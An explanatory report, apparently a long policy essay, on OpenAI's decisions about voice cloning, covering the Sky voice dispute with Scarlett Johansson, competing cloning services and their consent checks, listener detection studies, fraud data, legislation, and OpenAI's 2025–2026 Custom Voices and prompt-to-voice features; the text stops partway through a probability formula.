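The best evidence of Sky's origin is The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, which draws on documents, recordings and interviews with people involved in the casting. The newspaper found that OpenAI had hired another actress months before Altman contacted Johansson. The casting flier specified nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging" voices, with no request for anyone like Johansson. The actress's agent, who spoke anonymously to protect her client, said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actress.

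OpenAI supplied the documents itself, and a flier wouldn't include a private remark. The audition recordings are stronger evidence. In the short clips that The Washington Post heard, the actress's natural voice sounded identical to Sky's. If she already sounded like that, OpenAI didn't need recordings of Johansson to produce the voice.

At NPR's request, a speech laboratory at Arizona State University compared Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reports that Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others. That would leave about a dozen actresses at least as close, and the laboratory's models often ranked Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell above her. The researchers estimated identical vocal tract lengths for Sky and Johansson, but Sky was slightly higher in pitch, less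 breathy and more expressive, even compared with Johansson's performance in *Her*. Visar Berisha, who led the work, called the voices "similar but likely not identical".

Rijul Gupta, whose company DeepMedia sells deepfake detection software, ran another comparison and found no match between Sky and Johansson's voice. He told IT Brew (*Synthetic media expert finds no voice match between Scarlett Johansson’s real voice*, 2024) that OpenAI was very unlikely to have cloned her voice, but that only OpenAI knew whether it had used her voice in training.

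Neither comparison is conclusive alone, because these scores vary with the software. But a clone of Johansson should normally resemble her more than it resembles Hathaway, so the results fit The Washington Post's findings. They also support Johansson's account that the resemblance she and her friends heard was real.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's leaders wanted a voice like Johansson's. Joanne Jang, who ran the voice project, told The Washington Post that Altman was travelling for much of the casting and that the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, made the decisions alone. Murati told NPR that she had to go and listen to Johansson's voice after people compared Sky's to it. But NPR could not establish whether Altman had privately told the people leading the casting to use Johansson as inspiration. His post on the day of the demonstration shows only that by then he was happy for the public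 to think of the film.

### A complaint without a clone

OpenAI could have faced a legal claim even if its account of the casting was accurate. The Washington Post quoted Mitch Glazier, the head of the Recording Industry Association of America, as saying that Johansson might have a strong case. He compared it to Bette Midler's suit against Ford in the 1980s, after Ford hired an impersonator for its advertisements when Midler declined to lend her voice. An American appeals court sided with Midler.

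After Midler refused, Ford hired another singer to imitate her, whereas OpenAI cast Sky's actress before it asked Johansson and denied wanting an imitation. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, told the newspaper that a jury would probably have to decide whether listeners could identify Sky as Johansson. He thought Altman's post and his two approaches to Johansson counted against OpenAI, because the company would have to explain why it was still pursuing her two days before the launch.

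Basing a preset voice on a willing, paid actor therefore protects a company from the charge of copying somebody's recordings, but not from complaints about likeness. OpenAI's stated principle was that AI voices "should not deliberately mimic a celebrity's distinctive voice", which does not cover accidental resemblance. Johansson called for transparency about how companies make such voices and for legislation to protect individuals.

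Protecting Johansson from accidental resemblance would hurt the actress who voiced Sky. That actress said through her agent that the backlash at times felt personal "being that it's just my natural voice". OpenAI had promised its actors above-market pay for as long as it used their voices, so pausing Sky may also have cost her income. A no-go list strict enough to block Sky for sounding like Johansson could also stop this actress from using a clone of her own voice.

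## Voice cloning outside OpenAI, and whether holding back reduced harm

In 2024 OpenAI limited nearly all its customers to preset voices in both Voice Engine and GPT-4o, but anyone who wanted to copy a real person's voice could go to another company. ElevenLabs had opened cloning to the public by early 2023, within months of OpenAI's first work on Voice Engine, and people abused it almost immediately. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023) reports that users of the forum 4chan shared clips that sounded like Emma Watson and Joe Rogan. ElevenLabs stopped offering custom voices to free users, released a detector for AI-generated speech and began banning accounts reported for harmful clips.

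ElevenLabs went on selling the feature to everyone else. At the time of the fake Biden call in January 2024, its rules still allowed clones of politicians if listeners would clearly recognise them as parody, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024).

### What anyone could use

ElevenLabs sells two kinds of voice clone. For an instant clone, a customer uploads at least ten seconds of speech, though the company recommends one to two minutes, and confirms having the right and the consent to copy the voice (ElevenLabs, *Instant Voice Cloning*). For a professional clone, ElevenLabs fine-tunes a model on 30 minutes to three hours of speech, which usually takes three to six hours. The company also checks the voice for a professional clone by having the customer record short samples and comparing them with the uploaded speech (ElevenLabs, *Instant vs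 professional voice cloning*).

The stricter check therefore applies to the product that an impostor is less likely to want. A minute of a stranger's voice from social media isn't enough to train a professional clone.

ElevenLabs has safeguards that help after someone has noticed a fake. It keeps every clone on its own computers and doesn't let customers export one as a file. It also says it can trace any generated audio to the user responsible. Its *Prohibited Use Policy*, last updated in October 2026, links to a form for people who believe someone has used their voice without consent.

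xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, describes a tougher process in the announcement of its own cloning feature, *Custom Voices*. A customer reads a phrase aloud, and software checks both the words and the voice, much as the Turkish telephone-assistant service does. xAI concludes that a customer can't clone someone else's voice or work from an old recording.

The company's developer guide, also called *Custom Voices*, makes that conclusion look a little too strong. Most customers create voices through xAI's website, but those on an enterprise plan can also send an audio file through the API. The guide lists every field they can fill in, such as the speaker's accent and the tone of voice, but none is for a verification clip. xAI may check these customers in some other way, perhaps by contract.

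Other people released models for anyone to download. In October 2024, academic and industry researchers published F5-TTS, which copies a voice from a clip of about 12 seconds. Its code has a permissive licence, but the licence on the trained model forbids commercial use. Voxtral TTS, from the French company Mistral, has a similar restriction.

| Tool | Voice sample | Terms | Consent check |
|---|---|---|---|
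| ElevenLabs, instant | At least 10 seconds; 1–2 minutes advised | Hosted | User confirms having consent |
| ElevenLabs, professional | 30 minutes to 3 hours | Hosted | Speaker records samples for comparison |
| xAI Custom Voices | Up to 2 minutes; at least 90 seconds advised | Hosted; United States except Illinois | Spoken phrase and voice comparison |
| F5-TTS | About 12 seconds | Download; non-commercial licence for the trained model | None on the user's own machine |
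| Voxtral TTS | 3 seconds can be enough | Download; non-commercial licence | None on the user's own machine |

ElevenLabs isn't clearly the best of the commercial services. In Mandarin tests by Yang and colleagues, which gave each system about 20 seconds of speech, listeners generally rated clones from two lesser-known services, MiniMax and AnyVoice, as closer to the original speaker than ElevenLabs' clones.

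### How well the services checked for consent

Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in early 2025, using existing audio of one of its employees. Its summary, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) names them as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. All four asked the tester only to tick a box or make a similar declaration.

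The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, did somewhat better. Descript made the tester read and record a consent statement, but Consumer Reports noted that a user could easily get around this. The review covers only what each service accepted when tested, so it doesn't measure how many customers were cloning people without permission. But it shows that several leading sellers accepted a customer's word that the speaker had consented, a year after OpenAI proposed checking that speakers knowingly add their own voices.

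At least one of the four has since changed how it checks consent. Speechify used to accept a form with the speaker's name and email address as proof of consent. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, the company switched that form off for every customer on 23 September 2026 and now requires a "consent challenge", which is meant to prove that the speaker agreed.

Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposes a "voice consent gate" for open models and supplies example code. Hugging Face hosts a large share of the world's downloadable AI models, so a gate in its online demos could reach many casual users, but someone running the model at home can delete the gate.

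### What listeners can tell

People mostly can't hear that a voice is fake, which makes consent checks more important. In a 2025 *PLoS One* study, Nadine Lavan and colleagues used ElevenLabs to make 40 clones of real people's voices and 40 synthetic voices that didn't copy a specific person. Listeners took the clones for real people 58% of the time and correctly identified human voices 62% of the time, according to Speech Technology's *AI Voices Indistinguishable from Human Ones, Study Finds*. With equal numbers of clones and humans, that works out at 52% correct, barely better than chance.

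Lavan said the cloning took little expertise, a few minutes of recordings and "almost no money", according to Queen Mary University of London's *AI-generated voices now indistinguishable from real human voices*.

To impersonate someone, a cloned voice must sound both human and like that person. Barrington and colleagues (2025) tested both in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person about 80% of the time, and recognized a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

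VIPBench, the November 2026 benchmark by Tang and Groh, seems at first to contradict this. Its 1,290 listeners judged the voices of 100 celebrities, and in 41% of responses they thought a clone and a real recording of its source came from different people.

But people often fail to recognize that two recordings are of the same person even when both are real. When Tang and Groh played two real recordings of the same celebrity from different occasions, only 69% of responses were "same". For two different celebrities of the same gender and similar age and accent, the figure was 26%. The 59% for clones is therefore about three-quarters of the way from the figure for different people to the figure for the same person. Differences in software, speakers and clips could explain the rest of the gap with Barrington's result.

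Neither study closely resembles a real scam call. In VIPBench, 78% of judgments came from trials in which the listener had not identified the celebrity, whereas a parent knows a child's voice well, and earlier research suggests that familiarity helps. Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Finding the Human Voice in AI* that clones also often fail to reproduce the way pitch rises and falls in natural speech. But a parent on a scam call is frightened, hears the voice over a poor line and has not been warned that it may be fake, and these conditions could easily outweigh these advantages.

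### Recorded harm and its limits

*V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) has the widest collection of cases. It combines 569 incidents from an AI incident database and two American fraud-reporting agencies with 1,067 reports collected directly from people in the United States, including voice actors, politicians and members of the public. It also includes 2,221 Reddit discussions. Visar Berisha, who led the comparison of Sky's voice with Scarlett Johansson's, also worked on the paper.

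From these, the team identified 82 specific risks in six groups. They include fraud, account break-ins, lost work for voice actors, false information, invasions of privacy, psychological harm and failures by the platforms that host the clones. The team argues that the risks are unevenly distributed. A star like Johansson can get lawyers and newspapers involved, while a little-known voice actor may have almost as many recordings online but far less power to have a fake removed.

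Two of their examples show the range. In 2020, criminals used synthetic copies of executives' voices to authorise transfers of more than $35 million. In January 2024, the athletic director of a high school near Baltimore cloned his principal's voice to make a recording full of racist remarks. Both incidents happened before OpenAI announced Voice Engine.

The collection is good evidence that these harms happen, but weak evidence of how often they do. Sharma and colleagues aimed to cover risks that people anticipate as well as ones they have experienced, and people who reply to a survey about voice cloning may have more reason than most to worry about it. The team also cites a set of recordings of celebrities and politicians in which 17.2 of 37.9 hours were fake. The set's creators assembled it to test detection software, so that figure isn't an estimate of how much fake speech is in circulation.

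Official fraud totals don't show whether OpenAI's decision reduced harm. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, counted $12.5 billion in reported fraud losses for 2024, including $2.95 billion from impostor scams. That category includes fake bank texts and emails from people posing as tax officials, and the agency doesn't count calls that used a cloned voice separately. Victims often couldn't tell whether a caller had used software or was doing an impression. So a change in the total from one year to the next wouldn't show the effect of voice cloning or of OpenAI's decision.

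### Whether misusers would have gone elsewhere

The best argument that withholding Voice Engine reduced harm is the size of ChatGPT's audience. ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users when OpenAI announced Voice Engine, and most of them had probably never heard of ElevenLabs. If ChatGPT had let them upload a voice to clone, people who weren't looking for voice cloning would have come across it, and some would have misused it on a whim.

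Ease of use is a weaker argument, because Lavan's team found the existing software quick and cheap. Voice Engine might have needed a minute less of recorded speech. That matters when a victim's only recording online is a voicemail greeting, but many people have posted much more.

The obvious objection is that determined criminals already had what they needed. How much this weakens the case depends on how many people would have switched to another tool, and on how well that tool would have served them:

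harm avoided = N × h × (1 − s × k)

Here N is the number of people who would have misused an open Voice Engine, h is the average harm each would have done with it, and s is the share of them who use another tool instead. The harm they do with that tool, relative to what they would have done with Voice Engine, is k, so k = 1 means they do just as much harm.

The following figures are invented, purely to illustrate the formula. Suppose 1,000 people would have misused the model and each would have caused $2,000 of losses, or $2 million in all. Withholding it would then have prevented these losses:

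| Share who switch | Other tool equally harmful (k = 1) | Other tool 90% as harmful (k = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 |
| 80% | $400,000 | $560,000 |
| 95% | $100,000 | $290,000 |

By withholding Voice Engine, OpenAI prevents at least half the harm if half the misusers give up, but only 5% if the other 95% switch to an equally good tool. In the bottom row, a small difference in quality between the tools matters more than the people who give up, because it affects everyone who switched.

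No one has measured s or k for Voice Engine. For organised fraud, s was probably close to 1, since a gang capable of laundering money could also open an ElevenLabs account. It was probably lower for a teenager who wanted to embarrass a teacher and would lose interest after a few minutes. Reviewers thought rival clones were about as good as Voice Engine's in 2024, so k was probably close to 1 too. Withholding Voice Engine most likely prevented a fair amount of casual abuse and very little serious fraud.

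The same reasoning applies to the people who lost out. Critics of withholding can point out that Alexis Bogan recovered something like her old voice through the Lifespan test, while other patients had no way to apply. Voice cloning may also make devices for people with speech impairments easier to understand. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* describes research which found that listeners understand cloned speech better than human speech against background noise.

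If scammers could switch to ElevenLabs, most patients could too. A critic therefore can't consistently argue both that substitutes made withholding useless against criminals and that withholding left patients with nothing. The patients who lost out were those the substitutes served badly, such as those who had only 15 seconds of usable audio or spoke a language that other services handled poorly. Honest users are also more likely than criminals to be put off by a doubtful privacy policy or a licence that forbids commercial use, so withholding may have hindered them slightly more than it hindered criminals.

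The problem with the substitutes argument is that every company after the first can make it, and if they all do, nobody holds back. Social Media Today made a version of it when xAI launched its cloning feature, arguing that the feature added no major new safety risk because AI tools would produce more deepfakes regardless. A tenth seller adds little on its own, but ten sellers competing on price and convenience make cloning much easier to find and use than one would. OpenAI was large enough for its entry to affect the whole market, which is some reason to judge it by a stricter test than the tenth seller.

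### Whether OpenAI set a standard

OpenAI might also have reduced harm by setting an example for other companies. By late 2026, xAI and Speechify both required users to do more than tick a box to clone a voice, and their requirements were close to the speaker check OpenAI had proposed in March 2024.

The timing doesn't show that OpenAI was responsible. Descript asked speakers for a recorded statement years before Voice Engine, and ElevenLabs announced in early 2024, before OpenAI's post, that it would block clones of some election candidates. For Speechify, public criticism by Consumer Reports is at least as likely a cause as a blog post from OpenAI, which wasn't selling voice cloning. ElevenLabs, the rival whose behaviour mattered most, still accepts a customer's own statement that they have permission to make an instant clone.

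OpenAI also couldn't easily set a standard for selling voice cloning safely, because it wasn't selling the technology. It could describe a good consent check, but until it built one and used it with ordinary customers, competitors couldn't see whether the check worked or how much it would reduce sales.

### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI had held back a model before. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

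This was a staged release in the ordinary sense. Each stage had a larger model than the last, outside researchers studied the versions already out, and after nine months everything was public. With Voice Engine, OpenAI kept the model the same, limited which customers could use it, and announced no stages.

The caution arguably made more sense for GPT-2 than for Voice Engine. No one else had published a comparable text generator in February 2019, so the delay kept the full model out of reach until at least August, when two recent Brown University graduates released their own copy. OpenAI also planned to let people download GPT-2, and it could not have taken the file back. Voice Engine had competitors from the start. It also ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could have opened access gradually, watched for abuse and closed it again if necessary.

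On the other hand, a convincing fake of someone's voice can harm that person immediately, while GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs that often wandered off the subject. OpenAI also had better evidence of danger in 2024 than in 2019, including an attempt to mislead voters two months earlier.

The lack of GPT-2 misuse in 2019 is hard to interpret. The fears may have been exaggerated, the delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may not have been good enough to be worth abusing. Voice Engine is similarly hard to judge, because such a small test would produce few scandals whether or not the model was dangerous.

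### What others did with the extra time

A delay is most useful if people prepare during it. OpenAI had urged banks, governments and the industry to take four steps, all of which remained unfinished in late 2026.

Banks have been slow to abandon voice login. Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity, even though AI had defeated the method. In November 2026 Tang and Groh still described speaker verification as widely used to secure financial accounts. They suggest adding a check trained on human judgments, which could flag clones that a conventional verifier accepts but a listener would doubt. The check would help only with clones that people can already distinguish from the customer's real voice.

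Lawmakers have done more to protect voices, mostly at the state level. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which the governor signed eight days before OpenAI's announcement, protects a person's voice as well as their name and image. It also covers anyone who distributes software whose main purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. California passed two laws later in 2024, one on contracts that allow digital copies of performers and one on digital copies of dead performers.

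Illinois has an older law with stronger enforcement. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to obtain written consent before collecting a voiceprint, and it lets individuals sue for at least $1,000 per violation. This may explain why xAI doesn't offer Custom Voices there, though its guide gives no reason. The law also creates a problem for consent checks, because many of them compare speaker embeddings, which a court might well regard as voiceprints. A company could then be sued over the check that stops strangers from copying someone's voice.

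Federal law still gives people no general right over their voice or likeness. The main proposal is the NO FAKES Act, which senators and representatives from both parties reintroduced on 20 May 2026. It would make people and companies liable for distributing an unauthorised digital replica of someone's voice or likeness, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026). Platforms would be liable for hosting one if they knew the person had not agreed. The bill exempts some replicas to protect free speech, and the new version adds a way for users to contest a removal.

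OpenAI endorsed the bill, as did the big record companies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, YouTube and TikTok. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company was "all in". The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026). S&P Global (2026) described the vote as sending the bill towards the Senate floor.

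On 30 September Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, single-handedly blocked the first attempt to advance the bill on the Senate floor, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) relays from Politico. He and Marsha Blackburn, the bill's Republican sponsor, have long disagreed about how to regulate AI. If the bill passes, it will override future state laws on digital replicas, so supporters of stronger protection also have some reason to hesitate.

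Sharma and colleagues reviewed the American rules and proposals and judged them fragmented and inadequate, especially for people who can't afford to enforce their rights. A right to sue also does little against a scammer who lives abroad or whom the victim can't identify. Likeness laws help singers and actors more than they help a grandparent who has wired money to a scammer.

Public education, the third step, is difficult to measure and can backfire. Listeners in Lavan's study mistook 38% of the real human voices for AI. Someone who has learned to distrust every unexpected call may hang up on a relative who is in trouble. A family password, or calling back on a known number, works whether or not people can tell a cloned voice from a real one.

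The European Union has gone furthest on tracing the origin of audio. Its AI Act requires companies whose systems generate synthetic audio to mark the output in a form that software can detect, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. The software company Fora Soft says the deadline for marking is 2 December 2026, and that ElevenLabs released a tool for checking its watermarks shortly before that date. Marking should make it easier for a newsroom or social network to identify a clip from a company that obeys the law. But a person answering the phone has no practical way to check for a watermark, and a criminal using a downloaded model can leave it out.

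## OpenAI opens voice cloning to approved customers, 2025 to 2026

At the start of 2025, OpenAI's developer guide still told customers that they could not copy their own voices. By the end of that year the company was offering the feature to businesses it had approved, and by October 2026 any customer of its API could create a new voice by describing it in words. The New York Times reported the purchase of Weights.gg on 15 May 2026, partway through these changes. OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers and the company's blog posts supply the dates:

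| Date | Step | Before or after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2025 | OpenAI says it is exploring custom voices for developers | Before |
| 30 September 2025 | The Sora app copies the faces and voices of users who agree | Before |
| 15 December 2025 | Changelog lists Custom Voices "for eligible customers" | Before |
| 22 December 2025 | OpenAI announces "broader access" to Custom Voices | Before |
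| 7 May 2026 | GPT-Realtime-2, which can speak in a custom voice | Before, by eight days |
| 8 July 2026 | GPT-Live in ChatGPT, with preset voices only | After |
| 31 July 2026 | Watermarks in some generated audio | After |
| 10 September 2026 | GPT-Live-1 in the API, with custom voices through the sales team | After |
| 16 October 2026 | Prompt-to-voice for all API customers | After |

OpenAI bought Weights.gg early in 2026, so it was already offering Custom Voices when it made the purchase.

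### A longer test than planned

In spring 2025, a year after the announcement, only a short list of partners could use Voice Engine to copy a voice. BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn't be allowed to use anyway* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement to TechCrunch that it was still learning from its partners, who were using the model for speech therapy, language learning, customer support, video game characters and AI avatars. The examples OpenAI published in 2024 leaned towards education and health, and did not include customer support or game characters.

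BGR also reports that OpenAI had planned to release the model through its API on 7 March 2024, under the name Custom Voices. OpenAI would have favoured developers whose apps had a "social benefit" or used the technology in "innovative and responsible" ways. BGR gives the planned standard price as $15 per million tokens. OpenAI already charged $15 per million characters for its preset voices, so BGR probably has the unit wrong, in which case a cloned voice would have cost no more than a preset one.

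On 20 March 2025 OpenAI released gpt-4o-mini-tts, a text-to-speech model that developers could instruct to speak in a particular style, such as that of a sympathetic customer service agent or a medieval knight. Developers could use only preset voices, and OpenAI monitored the output to make sure it matched them. But the announcement, *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025), also mentions "exploring ways to allow developers to bring their own custom voices". The post discusses only how to offer custom voices, whereas in 2024 OpenAI was still deciding "whether and how" to deploy voice cloning at scale.

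### Sora copies its users' voices

Later that year OpenAI began copying ordinary people's voices in Sora, a video app it launched on 30 September 2025, at first by invitation. The app's model, Sora 2, generates video with matching sound. Users could appear in the videos through a feature first called cameos and later characters. To set one up, they made a short video and audio recording of themselves, according to Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI's Sora 2 Lets You Put Yourself in an AI-Generated Video*.

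The feature reproduced voices. At launch, OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) referred to the "audio and image likeness" that the feature captured, and OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) states that a likeness "includes your appearance and your voice". OpenAI published no measure of how closely the copied voices matched the originals.

Under Sora's consent rules, users decided who else could put them in a video and could withdraw that permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts. Jeff Harris, who led work on Voice Engine, had said in 2024 that OpenAI wanted speakers to keep consenting for as long as anyone used their voices. Sora's rules came closer to this than anything OpenAI has documented for its business customers.

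Blocking videos of people who had not consented was harder. OpenAI said it blocked public figures unless they used the feature themselves. Within three weeks, users had still made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). The families of Robin Williams, George Carlin and Martin Luther King Jr. also complained. On 20 October, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and three organisations representing talent agents, promising to protect people's voices and likenesses.

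OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) suggests one reason its filters could miss a real person's voice. It describes software that scanned the user's prompt, the video frames and a transcript of the audio. A transcript records the words but not whose voice it sounds like, so if a user described Cranston without naming him, a check on the transcript would not detect his voice. The card gives test results for six categories of harmful content, including nudity and extremism, but none for copying a real person without permission.

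OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026. ChatGPT, which has a much larger audience than Sora had, never offered voice cloning. When OpenAI added GPT-Live to ChatGPT in July, more than 150 million people a week were using ChatGPT's voice and dictation features. OpenAI gave users nine preset voices and wrote that the new model was for "conversation, not voice impersonation".

### Custom Voices for businesses

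The earliest dated mention of Custom Voices as an available product is one sentence at the end of a changelog entry for 15 December 2025 about four new audio models. A week later, in *Updates for developers building with voice* on OpenAI's developer blog, Salama (2025) described the feature as a way for organisations to speak to customers in their "unique brand voice", and gave a customer support agent and a brand avatar as examples. Under the 2024 plan, one way an app could qualify was by having a social benefit.

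OpenAI most likely gave some customers access between March and December, in addition to the partners who had been testing Voice Engine since 2023. In March it was still exploring how to offer the feature. In the later post, Salama promises "broader" access, which implies that a smaller group already had it, and writes that the new models keep a custom voice more consistent and closer to the original sample than before.

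It is also unclear whether Custom Voices uses Voice Engine. The product's name comes from the abandoned 2024 launch, but OpenAI's posts and guides about it don't mention Voice Engine. The models they name include gpt-4o-mini-tts, which OpenAI built on the GPT-4o family. GPT-4o could already speak in the voice of a sample placed in its instructions, so OpenAI may have given customers access to that ability instead. Which model the product uses matters little for judging OpenAI's promises, because the company had proposed its two safeguards for "any broad deployment of synthetic voice technology".

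### The consent check

A business that wants to clone a voice has to ask OpenAI's sales team for access. Salama says OpenAI restricts access to ensure safe use, but the company has not published its eligibility criteria. Once approved, the business submits two recordings through the API.

One is the consent recording, in which the speaker reads a fixed sentence declaring that they own the voice and agree to OpenAI using it "to create a synthetic voice model". OpenAI's guide to custom voices gives the sentence in 16 languages, and the upload fails if the speaker departs from it in any way. The other is the sample that the model will imitate. OpenAI rejects the sample if it comes from a different speaker.

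The sample can last up to 60 seconds. An earlier version of *Text to speech*, from after the release of GPT-Realtime-2 in May 2026, set the limit at 30 seconds, so OpenAI doubled it within a few months. For GPT-Live, the sample must contain at least five seconds of speech, and OpenAI recommends a recording of 10 to 60 seconds with several complete sentences. The 15-second clip that Voice Engine needed would still be long enough.

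OpenAI seems to have had in mind companies that hire someone to record in a studio. Its guide calls the speaker "the voice actor" and recommends a professional microphone, seven or eight inches from the mouth, with a filter to soften bursts of breath. It also warns that the model will copy the speaker's pauses and habits along with the voice.

Each organisation can have at most 20 voices made from recordings. This is plenty for a bank that wants one voice for each of its helplines, and far too few for a public website where thousands of people upload clips of themselves. In 2024 OpenAI had forbidden its partners to build tools that let individual users create their own voices. The current guide does not repeat that rule for recorded voices, but the limit does much of the same work. (A customer might get round it by deleting old voices to make room. OpenAI doesn't explain whether deleted voices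 count.)

The business gets an identification number to include in its requests, but never receives the voice as a file. The voice stays on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI can cut off access. The drawback is that OpenAI has to store voices. Harris said in 2024 that the company discarded each 15-second clip after use. Now a customer cannot create a voice under Zero Data Retention, an arrangement in which OpenAI keeps none of a customer's content.

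### What the check would stop

The check makes it much harder to clone somebody's voice from recordings found online. A podcast or an old voicemail almost certainly won't contain the sentence OpenAI requires, so a customer who had only those recordings would fail. Four of the six companies that Consumer Reports tested in early 2025 would have accepted a ticked box or a similar declaration.

Impostors could make the consent recording with another company's cloning software. The software that compares the two recordings might well accept the fake, since good clones score far above the threshold that Saygili and colleagues used to decide that two recordings came from the same speaker. OpenAI hasn't published its own threshold or error rates, or said whether it also checks for synthetic speech. But these impostors would already have a working clone and would still have to get past the sales team,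 so most would have little reason to try.

Someone reusing a genuine consent recording seems a more realistic problem. The consent sentence names OpenAI but not the customer, the purpose or the date. Suppose an actor reads it for an airline's booking line, and an advertising agency later obtains the clip along with some of the actor's other work. Both are real recordings of the same person, so they should match. OpenAI ties each uploaded consent to one customer project, but nothing in the guide would stop the agency from uploading the same clip again. Requiring the speaker to read a random sentence that expires after a few minutes, as Saygili and colleagues' service does, would prevent this.

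The wording also affects how much the speaker has agreed to. OpenAI's 2024 rules required consent to be "explicit and informed". Someone who reads the sentence has given explicit consent but may not know what the voice will be used to sell. The speaker's contract with the business could specify this, as could the Text-to-Speech Supplemental Agreement, which OpenAI's guide cites for further terms but does not link to. The guide says that a voice can be "revoked", but does not explain whether the speaker can request this or only the customer can.

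A consent check can confirm that the speaker agrees, but it can't ensure that listeners won't mistake the resulting voice for a famous person's. A skilled impressionist of Donald Trump, for example, owns the voice they perform in and could honestly read the consent sentence in it, and the two recordings would match.

The check may also exclude patients like Alexis Bogan, as Harris foresaw in 2024. Even if a patient could read the sentence aloud, their voice might be too damaged to match an old recording. OpenAI's current guide does not include the exception for medical providers that Harris wanted, though the company could arrange one privately.

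### Clones that can hold a conversation

In 2024, partners used Voice Engine to turn text into recordings. By the end of 2026, OpenAI's customers could attach a cloned voice to a model that processes speech, reasons and responds.

GPT-Realtime-2, released on 7 May 2026, holds live spoken conversations and can use other software while it talks, for example to check a calendar. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) quotes the property company Zillow as saying that, with the new model and improved instructions, its voice agent succeeded on 95% of calls in its hardest test, up from 69%. The post does not discuss custom voices, but OpenAI's developer guide showed how to use one with the model.

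GPT-Live-1, which came to the API on 10 September, lets callers interrupt it. It costs $0.05 a minute, plus the cost of whichever model does the reasoning. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) again directs customers who want a custom voice to the sales team. According to the guide, GPT-Live-1 supports cloned voices only with English accents. Since 2 November every organisation using the API has been able to connect GPT-Live to a telephone provider and have it place calls.

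A voice clone that can answer questions is more useful to both helplines and scammers. The fake Biden call of January 2024 played everyone the same recording, which could not answer a sceptical listener's questions. OpenAI's approval process and consent check therefore guard against misuse of a more capable tool than the one it withheld. The company also has software that monitors Realtime API conversations and can halt any that break its rules on harmful content.

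OpenAI is meanwhile retiring its older text-to-speech models. A recent version of *Text to speech* lists 6 January 2027 as the shutdown date for three of them, including gpt-4o-mini-tts. OpenAI directs customers who only want a text read aloud in a cloned voice to use a small conversational model and instruct it to read the words without commentary.

### Voices made from a description

On 16 October 2026 OpenAI released prompt-to-voice, which creates a voice from a written description and needs no recording. A customer might ask for a warm adult voice with an American accent, a medium pitch and an unhurried delivery. OpenAI suggests describing nine qualities, including age, raspiness and how distinctive the voice should be. The description can be up to 2,000 characters long, and the customer can add a sample script for the voice to speak while the system creates it.

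Every API customer can use the feature without contacting sales. There is no consent recording because the voices have no original speaker. Creating a voice is free, and an organisation can keep up to 100 voices. They work only with GPT-Live.

Prompt-to-voice counts as voice cloning under the definition used here only if the result sounds like a particular person. OpenAI tells customers to describe the qualities they want and not to ask for an imitation of "a named person, public figure, or fictional character". It also bans children's voices. OpenAI doesn't say in its guide whether software rejects descriptions that break these rules.

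OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make part of this advice binding on customers. They may not use prompt-to-voice to reproduce anyone's voice without express consent and the necessary rights. They must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, leave OpenAI's markers of AI origin in place, and hold their own users to the same rules. OpenAI normally agrees to cover API customers against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property, but it excludes prompt-to-voice. If a voice created with prompt-to-voice led to a complaint like Scarlett Johansson's, the customer would probably have to pay for the defence.

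Such a complaint is easy to imagine. OpenAI's casting notice for Sky did not mention Johansson, yet many people thought the voice was hers. A customer can now get a voice by writing a description like the one in that notice, without holding auditions.

A customer who wanted a likeness could also keep trying. If each attempt has a chance p of producing a voice close enough to the target, and the attempts are independent, then

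chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

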